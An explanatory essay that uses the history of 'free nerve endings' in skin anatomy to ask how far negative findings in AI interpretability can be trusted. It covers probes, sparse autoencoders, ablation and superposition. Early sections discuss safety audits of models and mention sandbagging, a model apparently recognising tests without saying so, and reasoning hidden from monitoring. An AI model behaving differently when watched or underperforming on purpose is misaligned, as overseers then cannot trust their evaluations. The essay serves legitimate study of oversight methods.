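# Free nerve endings and "no feature found": how far labels of absence can be trusted in interpretability

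## What counts as a label of absence, and how neural networks are searched

A label of absence is a category or name given because someone looked for a structure and did not see it. One example is the free nerve ending, a nerve fibre that ends in the skin with no capsule or other sensory organ visible around its tip. Anatomists named it for what they did not see under the microscope, but researchers have since reported specialised supporting cells around the pain-sensing endings in mice, as *Demise of nociceptive Schwann cells causes nerve retraction and pain hyperalgesia* recounts.

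Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, produces statements of much the same form. A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. No programmer wrote down what the network learned, so researchers have to search for it. A report that they found no feature, no circuit or no effect on behaviour is a negative finding. The question is whether negative findings share the weakness of the nerve label, and how someone making or judging one could tell.

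### Two claims under one name

A label of absence turns a report that a search found nothing into a claim that nothing is there, in the skin or in the network. An honest observer can hardly get the report wrong but can easily be wrong about the claim. The two are confused because a name doesn't record the magnification and stain used in the search. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study that combined audio modelling with physiological measurements, notes that "failure of the measurement and absence of the effect produce the same number."

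Still, people are often right to infer that something is absent because they don't see it. Someone who looks around an ordinary room and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but seeing no flea is much weaker evidence that there are no fleas. The two searches differ in sensitivity, which is the probability that a search finds the thing if it is there. A related quantity is the detection limit, the weakest or rarest instance that a search would reliably find. One way to learn about both is a positive control, which tests the search on a case where the thing is known to be present, such as a room where someone has released a flea. Passing such a test is not always enough. In the audio study, the positive controls passed, and only a separate calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to reveal any plausible effect in an individual.

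*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how language models explain themselves, holds that a negative result supports only "not established", and only for the intervention, network site, outcome measure and strength tested. This strict rule is a sound default, but applied universally it would also allow only "not established" in the elephant example. The difficulty is deciding when a search was good enough to support a stronger conclusion.

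AI developers already base safety judgements partly on negative findings. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" (roughly, stable aims of the model's own that could lead it to do serious harm). The assessment included several person-weeks of work on the model's internals. Anthropic thought this work likely, though not certain, to have detected such goals if they were active in many contexts, but not likely to detect misbehaviour confined to contexts that nobody had studied.

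The evaluation organisation METR then graded the report's claims one by one in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It marked "Agree" for the claim that the assessment found no evidence of such goals, and "Uncertain" for the claim that the model could hardly have hidden them. METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the assessment, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

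Developers base many of their negative findings on behaviour alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model in use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But behaviour may become a poorer guide. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect internals directly. If safety work comes to rely more on such inspection, researchers will more often have to decide how far to trust a search that finds nothing.

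### What researchers look at, and what they look for

While a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Each number comes from one unit, called a neuron. For the single word "chat" in the French sentence "le chat dort", a language model may compute several thousand numbers per layer, none of them labeled with a meaning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to turn activations into text and back. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model apparently took a scenario to be a test without saying so, which is directly relevant to METR's worry.

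A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents in its activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Most searches assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, that is, to a fixed pattern of numbers which the network adds to its activations in proportion to how strongly the feature is present:

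$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, each $f$ is the strength of one feature and each $w$ is that feature's direction. If a layer has two neurons and the direction for French is $(0.6, 0.8)$, French text of strength 2 contributes $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the activations. Multiplying the matching entries of these two lists and adding the results recovers the strength: $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$. The assumption does not always hold, and some features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

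A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, like the one just computed. To build one for French, a researcher might record activations for a thousand French and a thousand English sentences, fit the weights, and test them on sentences that weren't used in the fitting. If the probe works, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

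A probe can find only a property that someone chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a property named in advance. It is a model trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once. A person or another model then names each latent by examining the inputs that activate it. A latent active on French sentences would be a candidate for the feature "is written in French".

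A latent may not match the feature it is taken to represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe how one concept can split across several latents, and how a specialised latent can absorb a broader one. For example, a "French recipe" latent might also carry the French part, leaving the general French latent inactive on those recipes. An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. They write that a search of the dictionary may fail because of the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data or the procedure that encodes each input.

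Features are what a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One much-studied circuit completes repeated phrases using attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, the circuit makes the network likely to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". One head records at each word which word came before it. Another uses that record to find the word that followed the earlier "Harry" and copies it as the predicted next word.

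Researchers test such a proposal by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part, for example by setting a head's output to zero, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the model no longer outputs "Potter", the head mattered. If it still does, the head may be idle, or another part may do the same job. Ablation also needs a comparison, because removing almost anything does some damage. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) picks out groups of heads that are active together and compares the effect of ablating them with that of ablating random heads. One candidate group in the language model OLMoE had passed every earlier statistical check, but ablating it had a large effect in the wrong direction.

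In activation patching, a researcher replaces activations instead of removing them. The researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, the copied activations carried something that can change the answer. If it does not switch, the researcher has a negative finding about those activations, at that layer, for that pair of sentences.

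### Superposition, or why single neurons mislead

The most obvious way to search a network is to check what each neuron responds to, which works if every feature has its own neuron but can miss features that are spread across several. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, so an observer who checks one neuron at a time finds no neuron specific to either feature, even though the network has lost no information.

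Superposition, a term Shi and colleagues trace to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues, is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which here means neurons in the layer. The features then can't each have their own neuron, and their directions can't all be perpendicular, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that this forces neurons to respond to mixtures of features.

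Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one neuron. The first feature raises the neuron's activation by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. An activation of $+1$ means the first feature is present, and $-1$ means the second is. Zero usually means neither is present, but it also occurs when both are present and cancel. If each feature is independently present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, both are present in $p^2$ of them, which is one in ten thousand when $p = 0.01$.

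How well an observer can recover the features now depends on the decoding method. A decoder that treats positive and negative readings separately recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best linear probe recovers exactly half, however rare the features are, because it must give positive and negative readings the same weight. Someone who tried only the linear probe might well report a weak or missing feature, even though the first decoder could read it almost perfectly.

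More neurons leave room for more directions. Five directions can be spaced evenly in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a simple readout along either one gives $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour. In wide layers, the interference between any two features can be far smaller. Shi and colleagues give the minimum total squared overlap for $d$ directions of unit length in $m$ dimensions as $d(d-m)/m$. For ten thousand directions in a thousand dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of about 0.03 per pair, where 1 means identical directions. Small overlaps still add up when many features are present at once, so the arrangement works best when few are.

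In these examples, the features and their directions are known in advance, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them. This is much of the reason they use sparse autoencoders to search for directions instead of neurons. It is also why nobody can simply count the features a given dictionary has missed.

### Three meanings of "finer"

One instrument can be better than another in at least three ways: resolution (how small a thing it shows), coverage (how much it examines), and specificity (whether it marks only the target). The instrument with the finest resolution is therefore not necessarily the most trustworthy. Microscopes and network tools trade these qualities off in similar ways.

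| Instrument | Resolution | Coverage | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope, silver stain | About 0.2 micrometres | Whole slices of tissue | Some stains also colour connective tissue |
| Electron microscope | About a nanometre | Very thin, small sections | Shows structure of every kind; the observer must recognise the nerve |
| Confocal microscope, fluorescent antibody | Similar to the light microscope | Thick sections, so a fibre can be followed | High where only nerves carry the stained protein |
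| Single-neuron inspection | One neuron | Can include every neuron | Poor under superposition |
| Linear probe | One direction | One named property, usually one layer at a time | May pick up a correlated property |
| Sparse autoencoder | One direction per latent | Many properties, limited by dictionary and training data | Varies from latent to latent |
| Ablation | The size of the part removed | Only the parts and inputs tried | May cause unrelated damage |

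A high-resolution search can still miss something if it covers too little tissue, though resolution gets most of the attention. *Ultrastructure and Cytochemistry of Human Cutaneous Nerves* (1973) reports finding no free nerve endings in human skin under the electron microscope, though it allows that they may occur. Later work with confocal microscopes, which have much lower resolution, found thin nerve fibres ending in the outer layer of the skin at every body site examined. The electron microscope search probably missed them because each section was less than a tenth of a micrometre thick. A winding fibre passes in and out of such a thin section, and the fragment left behind is easy to overlook or mistake for something else.

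The same can happen in a network. Moving from neurons to latents improves resolution, since a latent can pick out a direction that no neuron lines up with. But it may reduce coverage, because a dictionary trained on ordinary web text can lack a latent for something rare, and rare things are often what safety researchers are looking for. A larger dictionary might include the missing latent without making the others more specific.

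Specificity needs a separate check. A probe for French that actually responds to accented letters will miss French sentences without accents and fire on Portuguese. To check whole methods, researchers use a random baseline, running the same analysis on a randomised network or dictionary to see what results the method gives when nothing was learned. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

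"Finer" can therefore mean that an instrument shows smaller things, covers more places or marks the target more cleanly. When a finer instrument contradicts an old label of absence, any of these may be the reason, or the instrument may have marked something other than the target.

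## Free nerve endings under successive instruments, 1838 to the present

In the usual short version of this history, anatomists with light microscopes saw nerves ending uncovered in the skin and called the endings free, and researchers with a better instrument later found that other cells had covered them all along. Sutherland (2019) gives a version of this account in *Pain Nerve Endings*, in which a study of mouse skin ends a century of dogma about "bare" endings.

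The term "free" did not originally mean "without covering cells". The best-documented error about coverings concerned parts of nerve fibres far from their endings. Electron microscopists corrected that error but then helped entrench another, which researchers corrected using a method with much lower resolution. Some of the old claims of absence turned out to be true.

### Fibres without myelin

A nerve is a bundle of fibres. Each fibre has at its core an axon, the long thin extension of a nerve cell that carries its signals. Many axons have a thick fatty coat of myelin, which supporting cells called Schwann cells lay down in segments. In 1838 the anatomist Robert Remak, using a light microscope, reported nerve fibres without myelin in the sympathetic nervous system, which serves the internal organs.

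Forty years later, almost every histologist accepted that such fibres existed, according to Louis Ranvier, who lectured on them in Paris. His lectures were published in 1878, and Beane's *Histology of the Nerves; a Contribution of the Latest Researches* (1882) is an abridged English translation. To test for myelin, Ranvier treated a nerve containing both kinds of fibre with osmic acid, which turns myelin black, and teased the nerve apart. Even the thinnest myelinated fibres turned black, while Remak's fibres took no colour. He concluded that Remak's fibres had no myelin, "or, at least, not enough to be acted upon by the reagent".

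That qualification amounts to a detection limit, and the thin black fibres in the same preparation served as a positive control. Anatomists still call Remak's fibres unmyelinated. Ranvier also had to rule out that they were strands of connective tissue, which osmic acid would have left pale too. Carmine stained Remak's fibres faintly and connective tissue not at all, and a red aniline dye removed any doubt.

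### Ranvier's missing membrane

Ranvier then asked whether Remak's fibres had an outer membrane, and whether the nuclei dotted along them belonged to separate cells.

Ranvier had already studied myelinated fibres with silver nitrate, which leaves black lines where neighbouring cells join, as he had seen among the flat cells that line a nerve's outer sheaths. On a myelinated fibre, it left a black ring at each of the narrow points along the fibre, now called nodes of Ranvier. He inferred that the fibre's thin outer sheath consists of separate segments joined at the rings. He compared each segment, which had a nucleus, to a single cell.

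He could see no membrane on Remak's fibres, but he knew someone might object that it was too thin to see, or that it bent light too much like its surroundings. So he tested for it with silver. He argued that any membrane would be the envelope of a cell, and that such cells would have to join end to end, as on a myelinated fibre. Silver nitrate would then show the joins as black lines. He made a great many silver preparations and never saw a line, and silver lactate showed none either. He concluded that the fibres had no proper membrane and no separate cells, and that the nuclei must all sit in one continuous mass of protoplasm, the living substance of a cell.

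Ranvier's reasoning was stronger than a simple report of seeing nothing, because he had replaced a search that might be too insensitive with an indirect one that had passed a positive control. He did not consider the question of the joins settled, and thought that other silver salts might give a different result. He also wrote that he knew of no method that could give an exact answer on whether each axon had its own envelope.

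He also avoided mistaking a bundle of axons for a single bare one, an easy error with a light microscope. In some preparations, he could see that each large Remak's fibre consisted of several very small ones, joined in places and separate in others. At high magnification, cross-sections of a dog's nerves showed clusters of tiny circles pressed closely together. He thought it almost certain that these fine threads were axons, and he pictured them embedded in the protoplasm.

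### Schwann cells under the electron microscope

Electron microscopists took up the question in the 1950s. In *Properties of Dorsal Root Unmedullated Fibers* (1955), the physiologist Herbert Gasser studied the unmyelinated fibres of skin nerves ("unmedullated" is an older word for unmyelinated) and their Schwann sheaths. A few years later, Ohmi's *Electron Microscopy of the Axonal Fine Structures and Wallerian Degeneration* reported that in the rabbit's sciatic nerve, two or more axons, each about 0.27 to 1.4 micrometres thick, lay in pockets in the surface of a Schwann cell. Gasser and others had described the same arrangement.

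The axons lie in the Schwann cell like pencils pressed lengthwise into a soft balloon, whose skin folds round each one until the edges of the fold nearly meet. The balloon surrounds every pencil, but the pencils remain outside it, and a narrow slit between two layers of skin leads from each pencil to the surroundings. Anatomists call the corresponding double layer of membrane the mesaxon. In a myelinated fibre, it winds many times round a single axon to form the myelin.

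Gasser concluded that a signal in one axon does not set off its neighbour, even when axons are packed together like this. He based this on his electrical recordings and on a model of a group of Schwann sheaths that he built from successive sections. In the model, he found that the branches of the sheath were short compared with the length of fibre that a single nerve impulse occupies.

Ranvier was therefore right about the bundles, and nearly right in placing the axons in the substance of another cell. He was wrong about the membrane and about the separate cells. A cell membrane is about a hundredth of a micrometre thick, roughly a twentieth of the smallest distance a light microscope can resolve, so he could not have settled the matter by looking more carefully.

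Ranvier's positive control misled him because he had tested the stain on a different kind of join from the one he was looking for. The black rings had shown that silver nitrate marks the join between two myelinated segments, which runs all the way round the fibre at a visible narrowing. His argument needed silver to mark the join between any two sheath cells. Schwann cells on unmyelinated fibres also meet, but without that narrowing, and evidently without whatever makes silver settle there as a visible ring. Ranvier had no unmyelinated fibre with known joins on which to test the stain, and nobody could have supplied one before the electron microscope. He had a better control for osmic acid, because the thin myelinated fibres contained small amounts of myelin, the substance he was looking for.

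### Where the word "free" came from

All of this concerned fibres along their course. Their endings in the skin have a separate history, which begins with a different stain.

In 1868 Paul Langerhans, a medical student in Berlin, published a description of nerve fibres in the human epidermis, the outer layer of the skin. *Innervation of the human epidermis* (Lauria, 1999) credits him with the first such description. He had learned to stain tissue with gold chloride from the pathologist Julius Cohnheim. The gold also coloured branched immune cells scattered through the same layer, now called Langerhans cells, which he wrongly suspected were part of the nervous system.

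"Free" was a category name for nerve endings by about 1884. In *Die Nervenendigung in der äußern Haut und den Schleimhäuten*, Krause divided the sensory endings of reptiles, birds and mammals into those inside terminal corpuscles and the "freie Nervenendigung im Epithel", the free nerve ending in the epithelium, and set aside a number of doubtful forms. A corpuscle is a small organ made of other cells around the tip of a nerve. The word "free" may have been used as a description earlier, since Krause reports that Odenius had described nerve fibres ending "frei" at the whiskers of cats, rats and mice in 1866, though the wording could be Krause's own.

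In Krause's division, a "free" nerve ending was one without a corpuscle, whether or not it had a Schwann cell alongside.

Some anatomists doubted that the fibres had free tips. In the 1890s the Russian histologist Dogiel described networks of fibres in the epidermis where others saw separate ends, and he attributed those ends to incomplete staining. A colleague who had seen only free ends there replied that such an objection was impossible to answer, and left the question to future research. His complaint was fair, because any fibre that seems to stop might continue unstained. The objection carries weight only if it comes with a way to tell a complete stain from an incomplete one.

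### Von Frey assigns the endings to pain

The physiologist Max von Frey assigned a function to the free endings. In an 1896 review, *M. von Frey*, Kiesow dates von Frey's first two papers on the sense of pain to July and December 1894 and a third, on the skin senses, to March 1895. Von Frey's long treatise on pressure and pain, *Untersuchungen über die Sinnesfunctionen der menschlichen Haut*, followed in 1896.

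Earlier researchers had found that the skin has separate spots sensitive to touch, warmth or cold. Von Frey probed between the touch spots with thin, sharp plant spicules and found points where a prick caused pain without any sense of pressure before or during it. He concluded that pain must have its own organs.

He then had to identify the organs of pain. *Melzack and Katz pain part 6b history* (2013), a set of notes on a history of pain research, reconstructs his reasoning as a match between two distributions. Free nerve endings were the most common endings in the skin, and pain spots were found all over it, so he concluded that free nerve endings must be the organs of pain.

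That was a reasonable guess on thin evidence. Anything else common throughout the skin would have fitted the pain spots equally well, and the argument did not require anyone to examine the tissue under any of them. Free nerve endings, a category defined by the absence of a corpuscle, now had an assigned function. More than eighty years passed before anyone reported using an electron microscope to trace the endings under individual pain-sensitive spots.

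### How the epidermal fibres went missing

Over the following century, several investigators doubted Langerhans's fibres, either denying that nerves entered the epidermis or playing down their number. Lauria blames stains that were too insensitive. A few investigators still saw the fibres. The frontispiece of Lewis's *Pain*, a composite drawing from methylene blue and silver preparations, shows naked nerve terminals below and within the epidermis. According to its caption, investigators had seen fibres reach the granular layer, near the top of the living epidermis, only in the finger. But *Ultrastructural Features of Human Intraepidermal Nerve Fibers* (Hirai, Kanbe and colleagues, 2007) reports that until the late 1980s most researchers believed nerve endings did not cross from the dermis, the deeper layer of the skin, into the epidermis.

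Electron microscopy had settled Ranvier's question but did not settle this one. In 1973, *Ultrastructure and Cytochemistry of Human Cutaneous Nerves* reported no free endings in either layer of human skin. The sensory fibres it describes end inside capsules in the dermis or at the boundary with the epidermis, with or without a Merkel cell (a touch-sensitive cell). It proposes that such contact zones are the main pathways by which nerves supply the skin.

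Part of this disagreement was probably about what "free" meant. A fibre that stops at the boundary with no Merkel cell or capsule is close to what Krause would have called free. But whether fibres continue into the epidermis is a factual question, and the search had failed to find them there.

Preparing the tissue could also damage it. Hirai and colleagues explain that keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the epidermis, shrink in phosphate buffer at the usual concentration of 0.1 molar. Wide gaps then open between the cells, with false bridges across them, and an observer has to pick out a thin axon in the damaged space. When the team lowered the concentration to 0.08 molar, they found little shrinkage and no false bridges.

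### Finding the ending by its function first

In *Fine structure of myelinated mechanical nociceptor endings in cat hairy skin* (1981), Kruger and colleagues reported a way to work out where to look. They recorded from single nociceptors (nerve fibres that respond to harmful stimuli) in cats and mapped the small spots of skin where an injuring stimulus made each fibre fire most strongly. They inserted fine steel pins on either side of several spots so they could find them again after fixing and slicing the tissue.

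Near each marked spot they found a thinly myelinated axon and followed it upward. It lost its myelin just below the epidermis, but thin processes of Schwann cells stayed beside it until it entered the epidermis. Some of the axons continued among the keratinocytes, where they lost their Schwann sheath and apparently ended. This pattern was consistent at the marked spots and rare in the surrounding skin. The comparison makes the result convincing, because without it the researchers might merely have found fibres that are present everywhere.

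The study gave von Frey's guess the kind of evidence it had lacked, at least for one type of pain fibre in one animal. Kruger and colleagues also suggested that the axon and its Schwann cell together form the organ of pricking pain where they enter the epidermis. Nearly forty years later, researchers presented a closely related idea as a discovery.

Kruger and colleagues also established criteria for recognising a free nerve ending. Munger and Ide (1988), in *The Structure and Function of Cutaneous Sensory Receptors*, applied them in a review and listed the main characteristics:

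- The axon is in intimate contact with the epithelium.
- Its Schwann cell covering is incomplete.
- Vesicles (small membrane-bound sacs) and other structures accumulate inside it.
- In the faster, thinly myelinated type, each axon has a Schwann cell to itself.

An anatomist could now identify a free ending mostly by what was there. Only the criterion of incomplete covering still referred to an absence, and it allowed for a partial covering. The criteria also unexpectedly widened the category. Anatomists had long listed the genital end bulbs of human skin as distinct sensory organs, but Munger and Ide judged that by these criteria they were only tangles of free nerve endings.

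### A blurrier method finds the fibres

The method that made the epidermal fibres visible again uses an antibody against protein gene product 9.5 (PGP 9.5), an enzyme found in nerve cells. The antibody sticks to the enzyme in a slice of skin, and a second antibody carrying a fluorescent dye sticks to the first. A confocal microscope then records the glow at successive depths. In 1989, researchers compared PGP 9.5 with five other nerve markers in human skin and saw more and brighter fibres with PGP 9.5, including fibres in the epidermis.

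A confocal microscope can show a fluorescent axon half a micrometre thick, even though it cannot resolve the axon's membrane, because the axon is bright against a dark background. The eye can see a star without resolving its disc for the same reason.

In *Pathology and Quantitation of Cutaneous Innervation*, Kennedy, Wendelschafer-Crabb and colleagues recommend thick slices of skin, 50 to 100 micrometres. They also warn against glutaraldehyde, a fixative common in electron microscopy, because it destroys the proteins that the labelling antibodies recognise. This made it hard to label a fibre and then examine the same tissue in fine detail.

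Hirai and colleagues counted the fibres crossing into the epidermis in 70-micrometre-thick slices of skin from one healthy 29-year-old man. They found 32.0 fibres per millimetre of skin on the abdomen and 17.4 on the lower leg. One man is too small a sample to establish a norm, but the difference agrees with earlier work that found more fibres at sites nearer the trunk.

These counts also give a rough idea of how easily an electron microscopist could miss the fibres. Suppose that a section is 0.1 micrometres thick, that it cuts the skin at right angles to the surface, and that each fibre is half a micrometre wide. The section touches a fibre's entry point only if the point lies within a band about 0.6 micrometres deep. In abdominal skin the expected number per millimetre is then

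$$32 \times \frac{0.6}{70} \approx 0.27,$$

or one entry point for every 4 millimetres of epidermis, and about half as many on the leg. Fibres running on inside the epidermis would add some further small ovals. Cutting parallel to the surface, as Hirai and colleagues did for their own electron microscopy, improves the odds greatly. At the same density, a square of basal epidermis a tenth of a millimetre wide should contain four or five rising fibres.

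The antibody also labels Merkel cells, which are not nerves, and Kennedy and colleagues point out that some fibroblasts (connective tissue cells) light up in their images. The best evidence that the epidermal fibres are nerves comes from patients. Lauria reports that fibre density correlates with the presence and severity of sensory neuropathy, a disease of the sensory nerves. In one person with diabetes, Kennedy and colleagues found a normal density in the thigh and no epidermal fibres in the calf.

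The report of no fibres in that calf is trustworthy because the same stain reveals plenty of them in nearly identical tissue, both in healthy calves and in the same patient's thigh. Doctors now use the absence of these fibres, which they once could not see at all, to help diagnose disease.

### Whether Schwann cells follow the fibres in

Hirai and colleagues thought the fibres enter the epidermis uncovered. Using an electron microscope, they saw four kinds of thin cell process among the keratinocytes of the man's abdominal skin, which they attributed to keratinocytes, axons, Langerhans cells and melanocytes (pigment cells). The ones they took for axons were pale and smooth, and lay directly against the neighbouring keratinocytes. None had a Schwann cell or a basement membrane, the thin supporting layer that normally surrounds a Schwann cell. Kennedy and colleagues likewise write that fibres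 lose their Schwann covering as they enter the epidermis.

A weakness of the identification is that Hirai and colleagues had no antibody label in the electron microscope and relied on appearance, chiefly the lack of a gap around the axons. They concede that a process of a Langerhans cell looks much like an axon when the section misses its characteristic granules. The same cells had confused Langerhans when he used gold chloride, and they were still hard to tell from axons in 2007.

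In *Specialized cutaneous Schwann cells initiate pain sensation* (2019), Abdo, Calvo-Enrique and colleagues described what they called a previously unknown organ. They bred mice whose Schwann cells made a fluorescent protein and saw a mesh of these cells just below the epidermis, with long processes reaching up into it alongside pain fibres. Electron micrographs showed that the processes wrapped fewer fibres as they rose and, inside the epidermis, touched only small parts of the nerve endings. One mouse line showed the epidermal processes particularly well, which they attributed to its brighter fluorescence, so with a dimmer label they might have reported that there were none.

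Abdo and colleagues rightly qualify "previously unknown" later in the paper. They identify the cells with "ignored" Schwann cells that an anatomist had described in the same place some 45 years earlier, when the standard view was that nerve fibres shed their Schwann cells on entering the epidermis. Their new contribution was evidence that the cells take part in sensing pain.

To test this, the researchers gave these Schwann cells in mice a channel that opens in blue light. When they shone the light on a paw, the mice pulled it away, licked it and guarded it. In a comparison line, most of the skin's other Schwann cells had the channel but these cells rarely did, and the mice did not react. Activating the cells artificially shows only that they can set off the nerve, so silencing them is a stronger test. When the researchers silenced them, it took more force to make the mice withdraw, and sensitivity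 returned within 24 hours. Responses to heat and cold did not change. *Sensory Schwann cells set perceptual thresholds for touch* (2024), another study in mice, also found the cells necessary for mechanical pain in almost all nociceptors but not for pain from heat or cold.

In *Demise of nociceptive Schwann cells causes nerve retraction and pain hyperalgesia*, Rinwa and colleagues looked for these Schwann cells in human skin. The paper shares three authors with Abdo's, so the two are not fully independent. One of the usual Schwann cell markers also labels melanocytes and another also labels Langerhans cells, so they looked for cells that carried both markers and lacked a melanocyte protein, and checked the result with a further marker. In samples from the lower legs of healthy volunteers, they found such cells near the boundary, with processes following nerve fibres into the epidermis.

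This conflicts with Hirai and colleagues' finding, though less sharply than it seems. Schwann cell processes may accompany only some fibres, or only part of the way, and the two groups looked at different parts of the body. Rinwa and colleagues don't report what share of human fibres these processes accompany. Until someone counts the accompanied fibres with a method that shows both the label and the membranes, the claim "no Schwann cells inside the human epidermis" remains in dispute.

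### Removing the Schwann cells

Rinwa and colleagues also tried to find out what the cells do by destroying them in mice. The mice carried a gene for diphtheria toxin that becomes active only in Schwann cells exposed to a drug, which the researchers painted on one paw. When they tested the method with a fluorescent marker in place of the toxin, the drug switched on the marker gene in 92% of the Schwann cells in the skin and in none of those they checked further up the nerve.

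Seven days after treatment with the toxin version, the number of Schwann cells at the boundary had roughly halved. Nerve fibres had also retracted from the epidermis, although the toxin did not target them, and the mice were more sensitive to pressure, pinprick, heat and cold. By day 35 the Schwann cells had returned to normal numbers, the nerve fibres had largely recovered and the extra sensitivity had gone. The groups were small, with three animals for the cell counts and four for the behavioural tests.

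If the Schwann cells help to detect painful pressure, losing them should dull the sense of pain. Rinwa and colleagues found the opposite, which they admit may seem counterintuitive. They argue that the whole structure collapses without the cells and that the surviving nerves become oversensitive, as they do after other nerve injuries. That may be right, but the experiment then provides little evidence about sensing. The nerve fibres need these cells to stay in the epidermis, so removing the cells also removes fibres, and it is hard to separate any sensory role of the cells from their supporting one.

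These Schwann cells and the pain fibres depend on each other. In a second experiment, the researchers gave mice a toxin that acts on a receptor found in many pain fibres but not in the Schwann cells. The fibres retracted, and the Schwann cells declined with them.

The old name may have hindered medical research. Rinwa and colleagues write that research on chronic pain and its treatment concentrated on the nerve cells because pain fibres seemed to end without any organ.

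### Keratinocytes around the fibres

Hirai and colleagues had noticed that keratinocytes lie against epidermal axons much as Schwann cells do elsewhere, and suggested that they might take over the Schwann cells' role. Erbacher, Britz and colleagues found that keratinocytes also enclose stretches of nerve fibre (*Interaction of human keratinocytes and nerve fiber terminals at the neuro-cutaneous unit*, 2024).

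Antibody labelling and electron microscopy were hard to combine, so the researchers froze skin samples under high pressure and embedded them in a resin that preserved both the fine structure and the proteins that antibodies recognise. They then labelled sections 100 nanometres thick with PGP 9.5 antibodies and viewed the same sections in an electron microscope. In all three healthy people they examined, some fibres tunnelled through keratinocytes for several micrometres, while many others passed between the cells.

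To look at more tissue, the researchers soaked ordinary skin samples in a gel that swells to about four times its original size, pulling the tissue apart evenly so a conventional microscope can show finer detail. They estimated that keratinocytes enclosed about 65% of the nerve signal in five healthy people and about 51% in four patients with neuropathy, but the values varied widely and the difference was not significant. The measure is indirect because it counts the nerve-labelled pixels that do not overlap with a dye for cell membranes. The percentages are therefore only a first estimate of how often enclosure happens, and the electron micrographs are better evidence that it happens at all.

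The enclosure's function is less clear. Erbacher and colleagues grew human nerve cells and keratinocytes together and, in three wells where the two touched, saw calcium rise in the keratinocytes before it peaked in the nerve fibres. A signal from skin cell to nerve would produce that order, but three wells are too few to establish that such a signal exists. In earlier work they cite, activating keratinocytes with light caused pain behaviour in mice.

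### What the name means now

Despite this, the term is still used. *The structure of sensory afferent compartments in health and disease* (2021) calls free nerve endings the common endings of most pain fibres. Thieme's *Oberflächensensibilität, Geschmacks- und Geruchsorgane*, a German teaching text, defines them as branches that lie within the epithelium and have no glial sheath there. Glia are supporting cells, and they include Schwann cells.

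How much the recent work undermines the label depends on the definition used. Krause's definition, endings without corpuscles, still holds unless the mesh of Schwann cells that Abdo and colleagues describe counts as a corpuscle. The criteria that Munger and Ide took from Kruger and colleagues require only that the Schwann covering be incomplete, and a process that touches part of the ending satisfies that. The textbook definition is hard to maintain if Schwann cells do follow the fibres into the epidermis, but enclosure by keratinocytes doesn't contradict it, because keratinocytes are not glia. Only "bare", meaning with nothing wrapped around it, is already false for some stretches of fibre in human skin.

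| Claim | Instrument behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remak's fibres have no myelin (Remak, 1838; Ranvier, 1878) | Light microscope; osmic acid in Ranvier's test | Held |
| Remak's fibres have no membrane and no separate cells (Ranvier, 1878) | Light microscope, silver nitrate | Overturned by electron microscopy in the 1950s |
| Some nerves end in the epithelium without a corpuscle (Krause, about 1884) | Light microscope | Held, unless the Schwann cell mesh counts as an organ of that kind |
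| Free endings are the organs of pain (von Frey, 1894 to 1896) | Fine spicules on the skin, matched to known anatomy | Supported for one type of pain fibre in cats by Kruger and colleagues |
| Human skin has no free endings (1973, with the reservation that they might occur) | Electron microscope | Overturned for the epidermis by PGP 9.5 staining; partly a dispute over the word |
| Nerves do not enter the human epidermis (general belief until the late 1980s) | Insensitive stains, electron microscope | Overturned by PGP 9.5 staining |
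| Fibres inside the human epidermis have no Schwann cells (Kennedy and colleagues; Hirai and colleagues) | Electron microscope in Hirai's study | Disputed since Rinwa and colleagues |
| Nothing encloses the fibres inside the epidermis | Light and electron microscopes | Overturned for some stretches of fibre by Erbacher and colleagues |

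## Other labels of absence in biology and medicine, overturned and upheld

Biology and medicine have other names that, like "free nerve ending", describe something by what it lacks. Later observers overturn the claim if they find the missing thing, and uphold it if a search that could have found the thing turns up nothing. Often they instead refine the claim, because the thing exists in a reduced or altered form.

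### A kidney disease named for a normal appearance

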